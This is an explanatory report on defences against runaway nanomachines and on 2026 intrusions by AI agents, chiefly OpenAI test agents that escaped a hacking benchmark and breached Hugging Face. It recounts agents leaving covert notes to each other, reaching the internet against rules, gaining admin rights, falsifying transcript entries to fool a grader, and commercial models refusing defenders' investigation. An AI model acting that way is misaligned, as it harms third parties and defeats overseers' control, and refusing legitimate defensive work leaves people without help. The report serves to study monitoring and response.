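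For the biosphere he settles for a slower check. Earth has about $3 \times 10^{26}$ cells, not counting bacteria, which he takes to be about half of all living matter. Visiting each cell once a year for 100 seconds would take about $10^{21}$ monitors. Together they would occupy about 1,000 cubic metres, less than half the volume of an Olympic swimming pool, and draw about 10 gigawatts, which he puts at 0.1% of the power humans generate. A milligram of attackers in a large redwood tree would meet its first monitor in about a tenth of a second.

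This would be a far better alarm than a heat sensor. The fastest replicator in Freitas's analysis copies itself every 100 seconds. If an outbreak began with one such machine, a monitor should meet one of its descendants after about 45 minutes, even if they consumed each cell completely before moving to the next. The machines together would then weigh less than a milligram. A heat sensor that triggered only at 4°C of global warming would take an hour longer, by which time the machines would weigh about five million tonnes. Monitors could also find dormant machines. If an attacker had scattered a billion inert seeds among living cells, yearly visits would find about 30 a second.

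However, Freitas's monitors visit only the cells of plants, animals and other complex organisms, so they would miss seeds lying in soil or on bare rock, and an attacker could hide among bacteria. The monitors would also make about $10^{19}$ inspections a second, so wrongly flagging even one harmless cell in a trillion would raise ten million false alarms a second. Freitas recommended research into telling friend from foe, but he assumed in his calculations that a monitor always recognises an attacker it meets.

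### A net across the sky

Freitas worked out one countermeasure in mechanical detail, a net to catch airborne replicators. A mesh of carbon nanotube fibres one nanometre thick, with openings 460 nanometres wide, would cover the whole Earth. The fibre would total only 2,200 cubic metres. Non-replicating robots would carry the net, each holding a patch about a tenth of a millimetre across and drawing power from a tiny solar collector. Each of a million launch sites, about one per town, would send an 88-kilogram load to just above the replicators, and the net would then descend and strain them out.

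At 10 centimetres a second, the net takes 24 hours to complete one sweep. The sky would be fully dark about three and a half hours after the machines were first detected. By then the net would be about a seventh of the way down, so it could not prevent the darkness. But growth slows once the machines shade one another, which Freitas says would let the defenders catch up. A day or two of darkness would do a lot of harm but would not end life on Earth, so in that sense the net might still arrive in time.

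The machines that slip through are a more serious problem. In the 24 hours between sweeps, replicators of the kind Freitas describes could multiply about 40-trillion-fold, so a sweep would make headway only if it missed fewer than one in 40 trillion. Some would be beyond the reach of any sweep. Freitas estimates that when the machines covered 1% of the sky, the average person would have about 10,000 of them in the lungs and the average bird about 40, and that about one insect in a thousand would carry one. He accepts that the net would need repeated sweeps and that birds and insects would need quarantine or inspection, but the descendants of one surviving machine could darken the sky again in two days.

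Freitas suggests filtering the air faster by using 10,000 times as much mesh and drawing the air through it at a hundredth of the speed. This would take no more power and would clean the whole atmosphere in about 15 minutes. The replicator population would grow by only about 40% between passes, so catching a little under a third of the replicators each time would be enough to shrink it. The filters would need about 44 million tonnes of fibre instead of 4,400. That much material could block the sun if it were spread across the sky, so the filters would probably have to be compact units or stand on the ground.

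The mesh would also be too coarse to stop one of the machines Freitas describes. He chose openings of 460 nanometres because he took that to be the width of the smallest possible airborne replicator, but his more ultraviolet-tolerant machine would be only 350 nanometres wide. A finer mesh would need only about 30% more fibre, but the makers would have to know they needed it before making the net.

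### NanoShield

In 2006 Freitas and Michael Vassar wrote the NanoShield proposal for the Lifeboat Foundation, an organisation concerned with threats to human survival. It opens by calling biological weapons and emerging diseases probably the most immediate danger to life on Earth. Its supporters also had larger hardware than a net in mind, but not as something to fund soon. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) quotes a spokesman, Philippe Van Nedervelde, as saying that the foundation would not be paying for "massive utility fog curtains" (utility fog is a hypothetical cloud of tiny robots that link together) or "orbiting laser platforms" in the near future.

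The fund's initial aim was a $30,000 theoretical study, which Freitas describes in *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"*. His computer simulations suggested that a machine could place carbon atoms very reliably at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, about 80 K, but some of the steps might go wrong at room temperature. One misplaced atom can ruin a part, and a microscopic replicator has no room for spare production lines or for checking every step. If errors were frequent enough, the replicator could never finish a copy of itself. Diamond-based replicators that live off organic matter might then be impossible, and Freitas wrote that they would at least become much easier to defend against.

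This would also help the defenders, who could keep making their machines while the attacking machines lost the ability to multiply in the wild. The defenders' factories could refrigerate the small compartments where atoms are put in place, and the finished machines would still work at room temperature.

An attacker with a factory could do the same, however. Weapons that do not replicate are harder for a shield to stop, because they never go through a building phase in the open. They arrive at full strength and start destroying at once, so the defenders' only remaining advantage is preparation. Because the weapons would not multiply, the defenders would eventually win, but perhaps too late. If the two sides were equal in number and each defender needed 1,000 seconds to find and destroy one weapon, clearing them would take at least 17 minutes. Drexler came to regard such weapons as a likelier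 threat than the replicating ones this kind of shield would work best against.

The Lifeboat Foundation still listed NanoShield among its current programmes in January 2026, as version 0.90.2.13. It also listed a bunker programme, which it described as a fallback in case shields such as NanoShield fail.

### Is the shield itself too dangerous?

Joy called such a defence "outlandishly dangerous". He objected to the shield itself, whatever its chances of success. Freitas and Merkle reply that without defences, hostile systems would achieve their purpose. They count it as a concession that Joy said in 2003 that people should do what they can to "give the good guys a head start". But Joy conceded only that defenders should stay ahead, and he could have believed that while still thinking a planet-wide shield too dangerous to switch on.

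Freitas's preference for defensive machines that cannot replicate is a better answer, because a factory-made fleet cannot grow out of control. Such a fleet could still do harm. An immune system sometimes attacks the body it protects, and a monitoring system that enters every cell would be well placed to do the same if it were badly designed or sabotaged. By Freitas's own formula, the $10^{11}$ monitors in one body could kill their host in about 40 minutes if they had the fuel and tools he gives the attackers. Monitors that only watched would need much less equipment, so defenders could leave them unarmed and keep armed machines in storage. But the armed machines would then have to travel to the site of an attack, giving the attackers time to multiply.

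In *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, Brad Templeton, then at the Foresight Nanotech Institute, recounts a dinner with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thought the move away from self-replicating machines was largely political and expected that they would still be needed to fight hostile ones. Templeton disagreed, arguing that factory-made defenders can attack at once, while self-replicating defenders may be unable to fight and copy themselves at the same time. He added that a factory could send out huge numbers of machines before a single self-replicating defender had finished its first copy. For emergencies, he suggested larger factories that make more factories, all under human control.

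Templeton's argument is strong for a small outbreak found early, which is the case he had in mind. If attackers have already multiplied in many places, the factories have to expand faster than the attackers multiply, or the defenders will never catch up. Kurzweil's position makes more sense in that situation, but it brings back the danger Joy feared.

### Marlow's superswarm

Marlow called active shields "seemingly suicidal". As he understood them, they would put weapons of mass destruction under the control of non-human intelligences and need an infallible artificial intelligence that might never exist. This overstates what Drexler had in mind. Drexler wanted AI systems to help design the shield, but his missile defence only follows a fixed rule.

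His alternative, described in an appendix to his thriller *Nano*, is a "superswarm" of machines without true intelligence. They would be spread through the air, the oceans and the ground and programmed to take hostile nanomachines apart. He wrote that the program could not be simple but must not be overly complex. He rejected nuclear weapons, partly because the blast could carry a surviving replicator elsewhere and partly because there would be no time to check that the alarm was real before launching. The superswarm would already be at the scene and would multiply when it met an attack, preferably using the attackers' atoms as raw material.

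In Marlow's design, every machine would transmit a continuous all-clear signal, because an attacker might destroy the nearest machines before they could report anything. Silence would trigger the counterattack, so jamming the signal would only alert the defenders. Scouts would also have to deliver reports physically, at changing times and places, to expose impostors. The swarm would have no central command for an enemy to capture, and its healthy parts could attack parts that had gone wrong.

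Marlow wrote that if the superswarm itself went wrong on a large scale, "there will be no stopping it", because the destruction would begin everywhere at once. He called the plan insane in its own way and said he was proposing it for discussion rather than recommending that anyone build it.

The plan lacks the main safety feature of Freitas's defenders, their inability to multiply. Marlow believed that a false alarm would do little damage because the swarm would attack only hostile machines. But any interruption of the all-clear signal would start a wave of replication that consumed material from the surroundings, so a fault in the transmitters could cause the disaster that the swarm was supposed to prevent. Decentralisation protects against the capture of a headquarters, but much less against a flaw in the program, because every machine would be running it.

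### An attacker who has studied the shield

Drexler's laboratory arms race would prepare a shield for opponents its designers had thought of, but a real opponent could study the finished shield. Because the shield would have to be present everywhere to work everywhere, anyone could collect samples of it from the air or soil and test new attackers against them in private. The defenders would have no samples of the attackers until the attack had begun. Such tests might reveal the 460-nanometre mesh, for example. An attacker might also need only to lengthen the search. Machines disguised well enough to raise the destroying time from 10 seconds to 1,000 would force the defenders to field a hundred times as many machines. Marlow's swarm has the same weakness, since Marlow promises complete victory only if the swarm can detect disguised machines.

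Drexler's answer was the million-year lead. If the defenders' AI systems had explored far more designs than any attacker could, they might already have encountered whatever the attacker came up with. This requires the defenders to get and keep much better AI than anyone else. Freitas more cautiously assumed only that the two sides had equal technology, but his three advantages do not help a defender who fails to recognise an attacker.

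### Getting there first

All these schemes use the technology they are meant to defend against. Freitas says that adequate defences are easy to conceive with nanotechnology "of comparable sophistication" to the attackers', and Marlow admits that his superswarm could not exist before the threat did. He expects the greatest danger at the beginning, when a laboratory can build a replicator and nobody has a shield yet. He suggests putting the first laboratories in remote places, each with a fusion bomb set to go off if anything escapes.

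The gap could be short if somebody had already designed and tested the shield. A one-kilogram factory could grow to about 2,000 tonnes, the mass of all the biosphere monitors, in about six hours if it took 1,000 seconds to build its own mass, as Drexler estimated, and had unlimited energy and raw materials. Distributing the monitors would take longer. Testing is harder, because nobody could try out a shield against real replicators without first building some. Freitas recommended starting with work that needs no nanomachines, such as simulating attacks and countermeasures and designing monitoring systems.

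Freitas and Merkle go further and argue that a ban on the research would make the world more dangerous. They expect any ban to fail and to hold back responsible groups most, since those groups would obey it and would otherwise be developing defences. They quote the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who points to an 1875 British law against private experiments with explosives and rockets. According to Reynolds, the result was that German missiles bombarded London rather than the other way round.

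The general point about who obeys a ban is sound, but the historical example is weak. Nearly 70 years separated the law from the missiles, and many things other than a ban on private experiments decided which country built rockets first. The argument also works only against a total ban. Freitas had called for an immediate international moratorium only on building artificial replicators that forage for themselves, with an exemption for software simulations. That would leave defenders free to develop factories, sensors and machines that cannot replicate, but it would stop them from building replicators to test a shield against.

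## How quickly have real intrusions by AI agents been noticed and stopped?

Logs from some real intrusions by AI agents are precise enough to time the response to the minute. In the best documented case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face cut them off about two and a half days later. OpenAI took nine days to find out that the attackers were its own agents, although some of its staff had seen warning signs in May.

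Much of the timeline comes from the two companies themselves. OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August 2026, after hiring the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. On the same day, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, published a separate analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They read about 1,300 agent transcripts with the help of AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They had agreed not to assess OpenAI's investigation, so they cannot confirm OpenAI's account of who noticed what inside the company.

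### Three warnings at OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in isolated environments, with some safeguards switched off to measure the most the agents could do. The agents shared one internal service, a store of software packages called Artifactory. In May, agents in other training runs had started leaving each other notes there, and by 26 May some had used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access around then, but OpenAI does not describe any response.

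On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package store. The next day, a monitoring tool detected signs of probing on the internal network and raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test.

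Detecting, confirming and attributing the activity all worked, apparently within a day or so, but the decision about how to respond failed. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice, but the setting probably made it easy to give. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so an alarm about a network probe could look like a sign that the test was working.

The agents kept their administrator rights for another eight days. Late on 4 July, their traffic overloaded the package store and it went down. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found the unauthorised access, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the next day they had blocked the flaws they knew of, started a fresh copy of the store without the old messages, and told the software's maker, JFrog, about the vulnerability. Responders had identified the message board more than a week earlier, but according to OpenAI,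 the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about it or understand its significance.

OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The earliest transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received start at about 21:00 UTC that day, and agents were back on the internet three hours later. By the following afternoon they had a new message board. OpenAI had deleted the old messages, but the model behind most of the attack had been in training while the first board existed, and deleting the messages could not remove what the model had learned from using it.

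Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

The earliest action that Hugging Face later recovered dates from 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July, when the agents were still working from machines elsewhere. They first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, and posted working credentials to their message board 26 minutes later.

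The attack grew by recruitment. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them eventually used the message board. Fifty-three had posted within three hours of the board's first message, and 76 within six. After the break-in at Hugging Face began, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%, and roughly 700 took part in total. The number of attackers rose sharply and then reached a limit, because agents could recruit only others that OpenAI had already started, so an exponential curve fits the growth poorly. The limit did little to protect Hugging Face, since most of the recruiting was over by Saturday afternoon.

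The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 on Saturday. Within 13 hours they had gone from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports about 17,600 recovered actions, 7,677 of them on Saturday, or one every 11 seconds on average that day.

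Hugging Face has not been specific about when it first noticed the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected it "earlier this week", which points to Monday the 13th. The company credited AI-assisted detection, in which a language model sorts through its security data, and said that several signals taken together revealed the break-in. According to noze, the company's later timeline shows that several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but their urgency was not raised as it should have been, so nobody connected them in time. Both accounts can be true if the AI system made the connection late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

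On Monday 13 July Hugging Face cut the agents' network access. It revoked the credentials they had stolen, closed the flaws they had used to get in and rebuilt the compromised machines. It also asked Modal, a cloud provider, to lock the agents out of a customer's rented machine that they had been using as a base. In its written reasoning, one agent noted that its credential was now invalid and considered telling the others. Another took the error message to mean that the service was overloaded, and decided to wait.

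The agents' last recovered action came at 14:14 UTC that day, 46 hours after their first command on a Hugging Face server. They had needed less than a third of that time to gain administrator-level access across several clusters. The staff seem to have acted fast once they understood what was happening, but by then the agents had copied private data and source code.

Hugging Face was also lucky. At about 01:30 on Sunday, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Some outside process probably killed them, but the researchers could not identify it. It was apparently not a response to the intrusion, since OpenAI did not yet know about the intrusion. Activity fell sharply, though the remaining agents still got into the company's internal network that night and downloaded source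 code. Without the shutdown, Hugging Face would have faced a larger and better coordinated attack on Monday.

### Reading 17,600 actions

Hugging Face had to work out what the agents had done before it could be sure it had shut them out. A person who spent one minute on each recovered action would need nearly 300 hours. Hugging Face gave the job to AI systems, which it says finished in hours what would normally take days. It had a good record to work from. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it retrieved some of the agents' own logs from their outside base while it was stopping the intrusion.

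The first AI models Hugging Face tried refused to help it investigate the attack. They were commercial models run by other companies, and their safety filters could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. It advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one. It does not say how much time it lost to the refusals.

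According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest after decoding the agents' messages. If Hugging Face had revoked only the credentials in that first quarter, many of the others might still have worked and let the agents back in.

### Finding out who the attacker was

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, the company knew that an AI system had carried it out but not which one. The attack had come through machines and accounts belonging to uninvolved third parties. The software appeared to be based on a tool for security research, and the model behind it could have been a commercial one with its safeguards defeated or one that anyone can download.

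OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried that the break-in might have affected its own data. Hugging Face publicly described the attacker as an autonomous system built on a security-research tool, a description that would have fitted the tests OpenAI was running that week. OpenAI's report does not mention anyone making the connection.

A separate alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Responders investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them after the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server, but OpenAI does not say when Hugging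 Face found it.

Each company therefore had evidence that would have been very useful to the other. They exchanged information a week after Hugging Face had stopped the attack, and only because the agents had set off another alarm at OpenAI. If the agents had triggered fewer alarms, identifying them might have taken much longer.

The delay mattered because Hugging Face could lock the agents out but not switch them off, and they kept running on OpenAI's machines for another six days. A longer delay, or a wrong guess, could also have had political consequences. Schneier argues that if the model had belonged to a Chinese company, the attack would have become an international crisis. For four days after the disclosure, nobody could have ruled out that the model belonged to one.

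### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

The alert of 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. It concerned unusual requests from accounts connected with the package store. The agents got much further before anyone intervened:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | Monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors |
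| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test |

The response took five hours and 34 minutes from the alert. The agents do not seem to have used the sensor credentials to blind the monitoring, but an attacker that wanted to stay hidden would have had a reason to try.

Responders contained the intrusion within hours, but eradication took ten days. In the first hours of 20 July, after the test was stopped, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI shut down the model family's remaining workloads by 23 July and stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it found one more version from the same family still in use and shut that down too.

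One of the break-ins on 19 July shows why the second job matters. In a separate test, agents running on a different model came across material that the earlier attackers had left in the package store, and used it to regain administrator rights. Because these agents had not taken part in the original attack, stopping the original attackers would not have stopped them.

### Pausing first

OpenAI now uses an AI monitor to read the agents' reasoning and actions during training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging anything worrying. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

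OpenAI can tolerate many false alarms because a paused test can start again later. The new rule would also have changed the outcome on 27 June, when the alarm was real but staff believed it was harmless. Under the rule, their belief would not have been enough to let the test continue.

According to OpenAI, the new monitor would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even if the staff had then taken the full hour that the rule allows, they could have stopped the agents most of a day before the breach. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident and improving its searches for this kind of behaviour, and the next incident may look different. The page would also have achieved little if the person who received it had made the same judgement as the on-call staff did in June.

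The monitor's access to the agents' reasoning may be its greatest strength, because a monitor that checked only the recorded actions might have missed some of what happened. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained entries that agents had falsified. These were small trials meant to fool an automated marking system that the agents wrongly believed would check how they had reached their answers. The agents showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, and they often wrote openly about what they planned to do. OpenAI says that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in transcripts it supplied to outside researchers, unless the monitors use a different record.

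### Different people learned at different times

The table lists the main incidents made public between November 2025 and September 2026. It lists the two break-ins at OpenAI separately because the company handled them so differently. A dash means no date is given, though the date may be known.

| Incident | Start | First detection | Source identified | Containment | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
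| Espionage campaign GTG-1002 | — | Mid-September 2025 | — | — | November 2025 |
| Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests | April 2026 | — | — | — | 30 July 2026 |
| Test of Google's Gemini | May 2026 | — | — | — | September 2026 |
| Access to a Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August 2026 | — | — | 10 September 2026, to the government |
| First break-in to OpenAI's package store | 26 June 2026 | 27 June | 27 June | 5 July | 5 August |
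| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | By 13 July | 20 July | 13 July | 16 July |
| Second break-in at OpenAI | 9 July 2026 | 19 July | 19 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September 2026 | — | — | Run stopped | September 2026 |

In the Hugging Face case, the victim knew of the intrusion within about two days, the public after five days and the developer after nine. In another case, an agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, on 18 June. The access was discovered between six and eleven weeks later, and the government was the last to learn of it, in a report on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed the three breaches in its tests between three and four months after they began. The Gemini incident took roughly as long to be confirmed. A government that relied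 on public disclosure would have learned of most of these incidents long after it could have acted.

Early detection did not always lead to early containment. OpenAI's tools noticed the first break-in within about a day, but the company let it run for another eight days. The tools took ten days to notice the second, but staff started shutting it down the same afternoon, presumably because of their experience in July.

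Most of the incidents arose from tests or training, where the developer itself could switch off the agents. GTG-1002, a campaign Anthropic reported, is the clearest exception because people ran it deliberately to spy on others.

The speed of the response was only part of the reason the harm was limited. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* against treating those datasets as the full extent of the attack, since the agents also got into an internal database, production systems and source code. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to reach protected keys and credentials, and the company found no tampering with the software it distributes. The agents were also not trying to do damage. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying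 to find out how the test was marked. An attacker that wanted to destroy or publish Hugging Face's data would have had about two days to try.

### Intrusions that nobody noticed

The table can include only intrusions that someone noticed, so the typical delay may be longer than it shows. Some were found only because a developer looked for them. While reviewing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) found that its agents had used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on other online services, and a few more accounts during other tests. OpenAI was notifying the services, which may well have learned of the access from OpenAI rather than from their own alarms.

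Controlled tests avoid this problem because the testers can examine every run, including those in which nothing went wrong. In a test in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in twelve. That rate comes from a single test and can't be generalised to the agents that businesses use every day. In one case, the maintainer of a software project, who decides which changes go into it, rejected an agent's malicious code.

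## Can automated defences keep pace with automated cyberattacks?

People made nearly all the decisions that ended the intrusions of 2026, and those decisions took hours or days. Automated defences can act within seconds, and most large organisations already run some. But organisations limit what these defences may do on their own, because a mistaken action can interrupt the work the defences are supposed to protect.

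### What runs by itself and what waits for people

Defending a network begins with logging. Computers and network equipment record logins, program launches and network connections. Software searches these records for signatures of known attacks and for unusual activity, and raises an alert when it finds either. In larger organisations the alerts go to a security operations centre, a team that watches the network and decides which alerts are real. If the team confirms an intrusion, it has four main tools.

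| Step | What defenders do | Usual practice | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating a machine | Cut it off from everything except their own tools | Often automatic for office computers, rarely for important servers | Its users cannot work |
| Revoking credentials | Cancel passwords, keys and open sessions | Automatic for some suspicious logins, otherwise by hand | People and programs lose access |
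| Patching | Install a corrected version of flawed software | Often automatic on laptops, but staff usually test patches before installing them on servers | The new version breaks something else |
| Restoring | Rebuild machines from clean copies | Mostly by hand | Lost data, or a copy that still contains the attacker |

No single step is enough to stop an attack. Isolating one machine does little if the attacker has already copied passwords that work on others, and patching a vulnerability doesn't remove an attacker who has already used it to get in.

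Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks that organisational politics holds back automation more than technology does. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that he considers it an "inconvenient truth" that automated defence may fall behind automated attack, because defenders have to worry about breaking things. The NCSC suggests ranking defensive actions by risk and automating the safest first. These often only advise a person, without changing the system. Chismon says that even this approach needs more research, because someone has to prove that a supposedly safe action is safe. For example, before software blocks an apparently unused connection, it would help if an AI system could show from the traffic records that no customer depends on the connection.

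Detection has run automatically for decades, but it can miss AI agents altogether. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used agents to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own cloud systems. One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event.

### Minutes to spread, two weeks to notice

Security companies call the time between an intruder's first access and their move to a second system "breakout time". CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, and the fastest at 27 seconds. It describes the average as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. These figures may not be typical, because they come from the company's own cases and it sells products that promise a fast response.

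Even if the true average were twice as long, people would have little time to discuss a response. The hour that OpenAI now allows for reporting and checking a flag would be too long on an ordinary office network, where an average criminal would have moved beyond the first machine about half an hour before the decision. Stopping the intruder on that first machine will usually require software that isolates the machine without waiting for human approval.

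Detection takes much longer. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that intruders in the cases it handled in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Long-term espionage and North Korean IT workers accounted for much of the increase. Such intruders try to avoid notice, and some hide in equipment at the edge of the network that keeps few records. The median is therefore a poor guide to how quickly defenders would notice a fast-moving attacker.

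Some criminals specialise in breaking into systems and then pass their access to a second group, which may install ransomware. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This is because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original infection, not because hacking became a thousand times faster. Defenders have still lost those eight hours, during which they could once have dealt with a minor infection before it became serious.

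### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI measures how well AI systems can carry out cyberattacks on their own. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10.

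AISI uses a separate set of shorter tasks to estimate the trend in the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Its figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. After a year, that would grow to 45 minutes at the slower rate, or about an hour and a half at the faster rate.

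Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because the test was almost too easy for them. Only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Lyptus Research separately estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, using a 50% success rate and ten human experts (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). The exact rate is uncertain, but both groups found that growth had sped up.

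Neither of AISI's first two ranges had any active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The results show that AI systems can take over a small, poorly protected network once they are inside it, but not what would happen if someone tried to stop them.

AISI's next range, Zero Energy, was much harder. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. It simulates a company with three separately administered networks, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software on each machine that tries to detect and block hostile activity). The builders planted no route for an attacker to find. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

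On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two AI models had solved its hardened cyber range. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, which is 16 minutes less than OpenAI's staff took on 19 July to stop the company's agents after the first alert.

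The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI describing the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", since larger budgets or better tools might have produced faster attacks. But the test was in some ways easier than AISI intended. A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. A Windows feature that protects credentials was switched off for technical reasons, and so were the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.

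The runs included no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attacks, which matters most for the question of pace. Endpoint protection alone did not prevent a takeover in any of the 23 completed runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC as saying that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks by themselves.

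### What an active defender changes

A few experiments have put AI systems on both sides. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes attacks by AI agents on several simulated networks. The attacks succeeded 41% to 100% of the time with no defender, and 0% to 55% of the time with an AI defender. In one military scenario, a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 contained the attack completely, leaving the attacker with none of the 15 machines after 48 minutes. In a simulated company, the defender tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%.

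These experiments predate the Astra models, and nobody has published a comparable test of Zero Energy with a defender. In the experiments, every successful move from one machine to another relied on credentials, so cancelling stolen credentials quickly may do more good than isolating machines one by one. Monitoring made the greatest difference to the outcome. The AI defenders also made some of the same security mistakes as human teams, so replacing people with agents would not remove those weaknesses.

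Monitoring matters so much because detecting a failed attempt can force an attacker to start again. Suppose an attacker has to get through five layers of protection, and each try at a layer has a one-in-five chance of working. If every failure sent it back to the beginning, it would need about 3,000 attempts on average, compared with only about 25 tries in total if it could stay where it was and keep trying. *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) reports a warning about a similar weakness from Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which published the paper. He argued in December 2025 that defence in depth, the practice of protecting a system with several layers, breaks down against adaptive attackers working on a large scale.

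If each failed try has a 10% chance of alerting defenders who throw the attacker out at once, the attacker's chance of getting through all five layers falls from near certainty to about 19%. If half of the failures alert the defenders, it falls to 0.4%. AISI's early ranges match the case where failed tries have no consequences. Layers are still worth having, but against an automated attacker that can keep trying, they mainly force it to make mistakes that someone can notice, and they add only a delay if nobody is watching the network.

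### Finding the flaws first

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender, and sets out 44 ways in which AI might affect the balance or the character of the conflict. Lohn found no single answer that covered them all. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* adds that defenders can take several actions to improve their odds.

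Defenders can look for flaws before anyone attacks, which is one of their main advantages. The US defence research agency DARPA has run two contests to see whether machines can do this alone, both of which banned human help while they were under way. In the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, competitors had to protect programs written specially for the contest. The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real open-source software with flaws added by the organisers.

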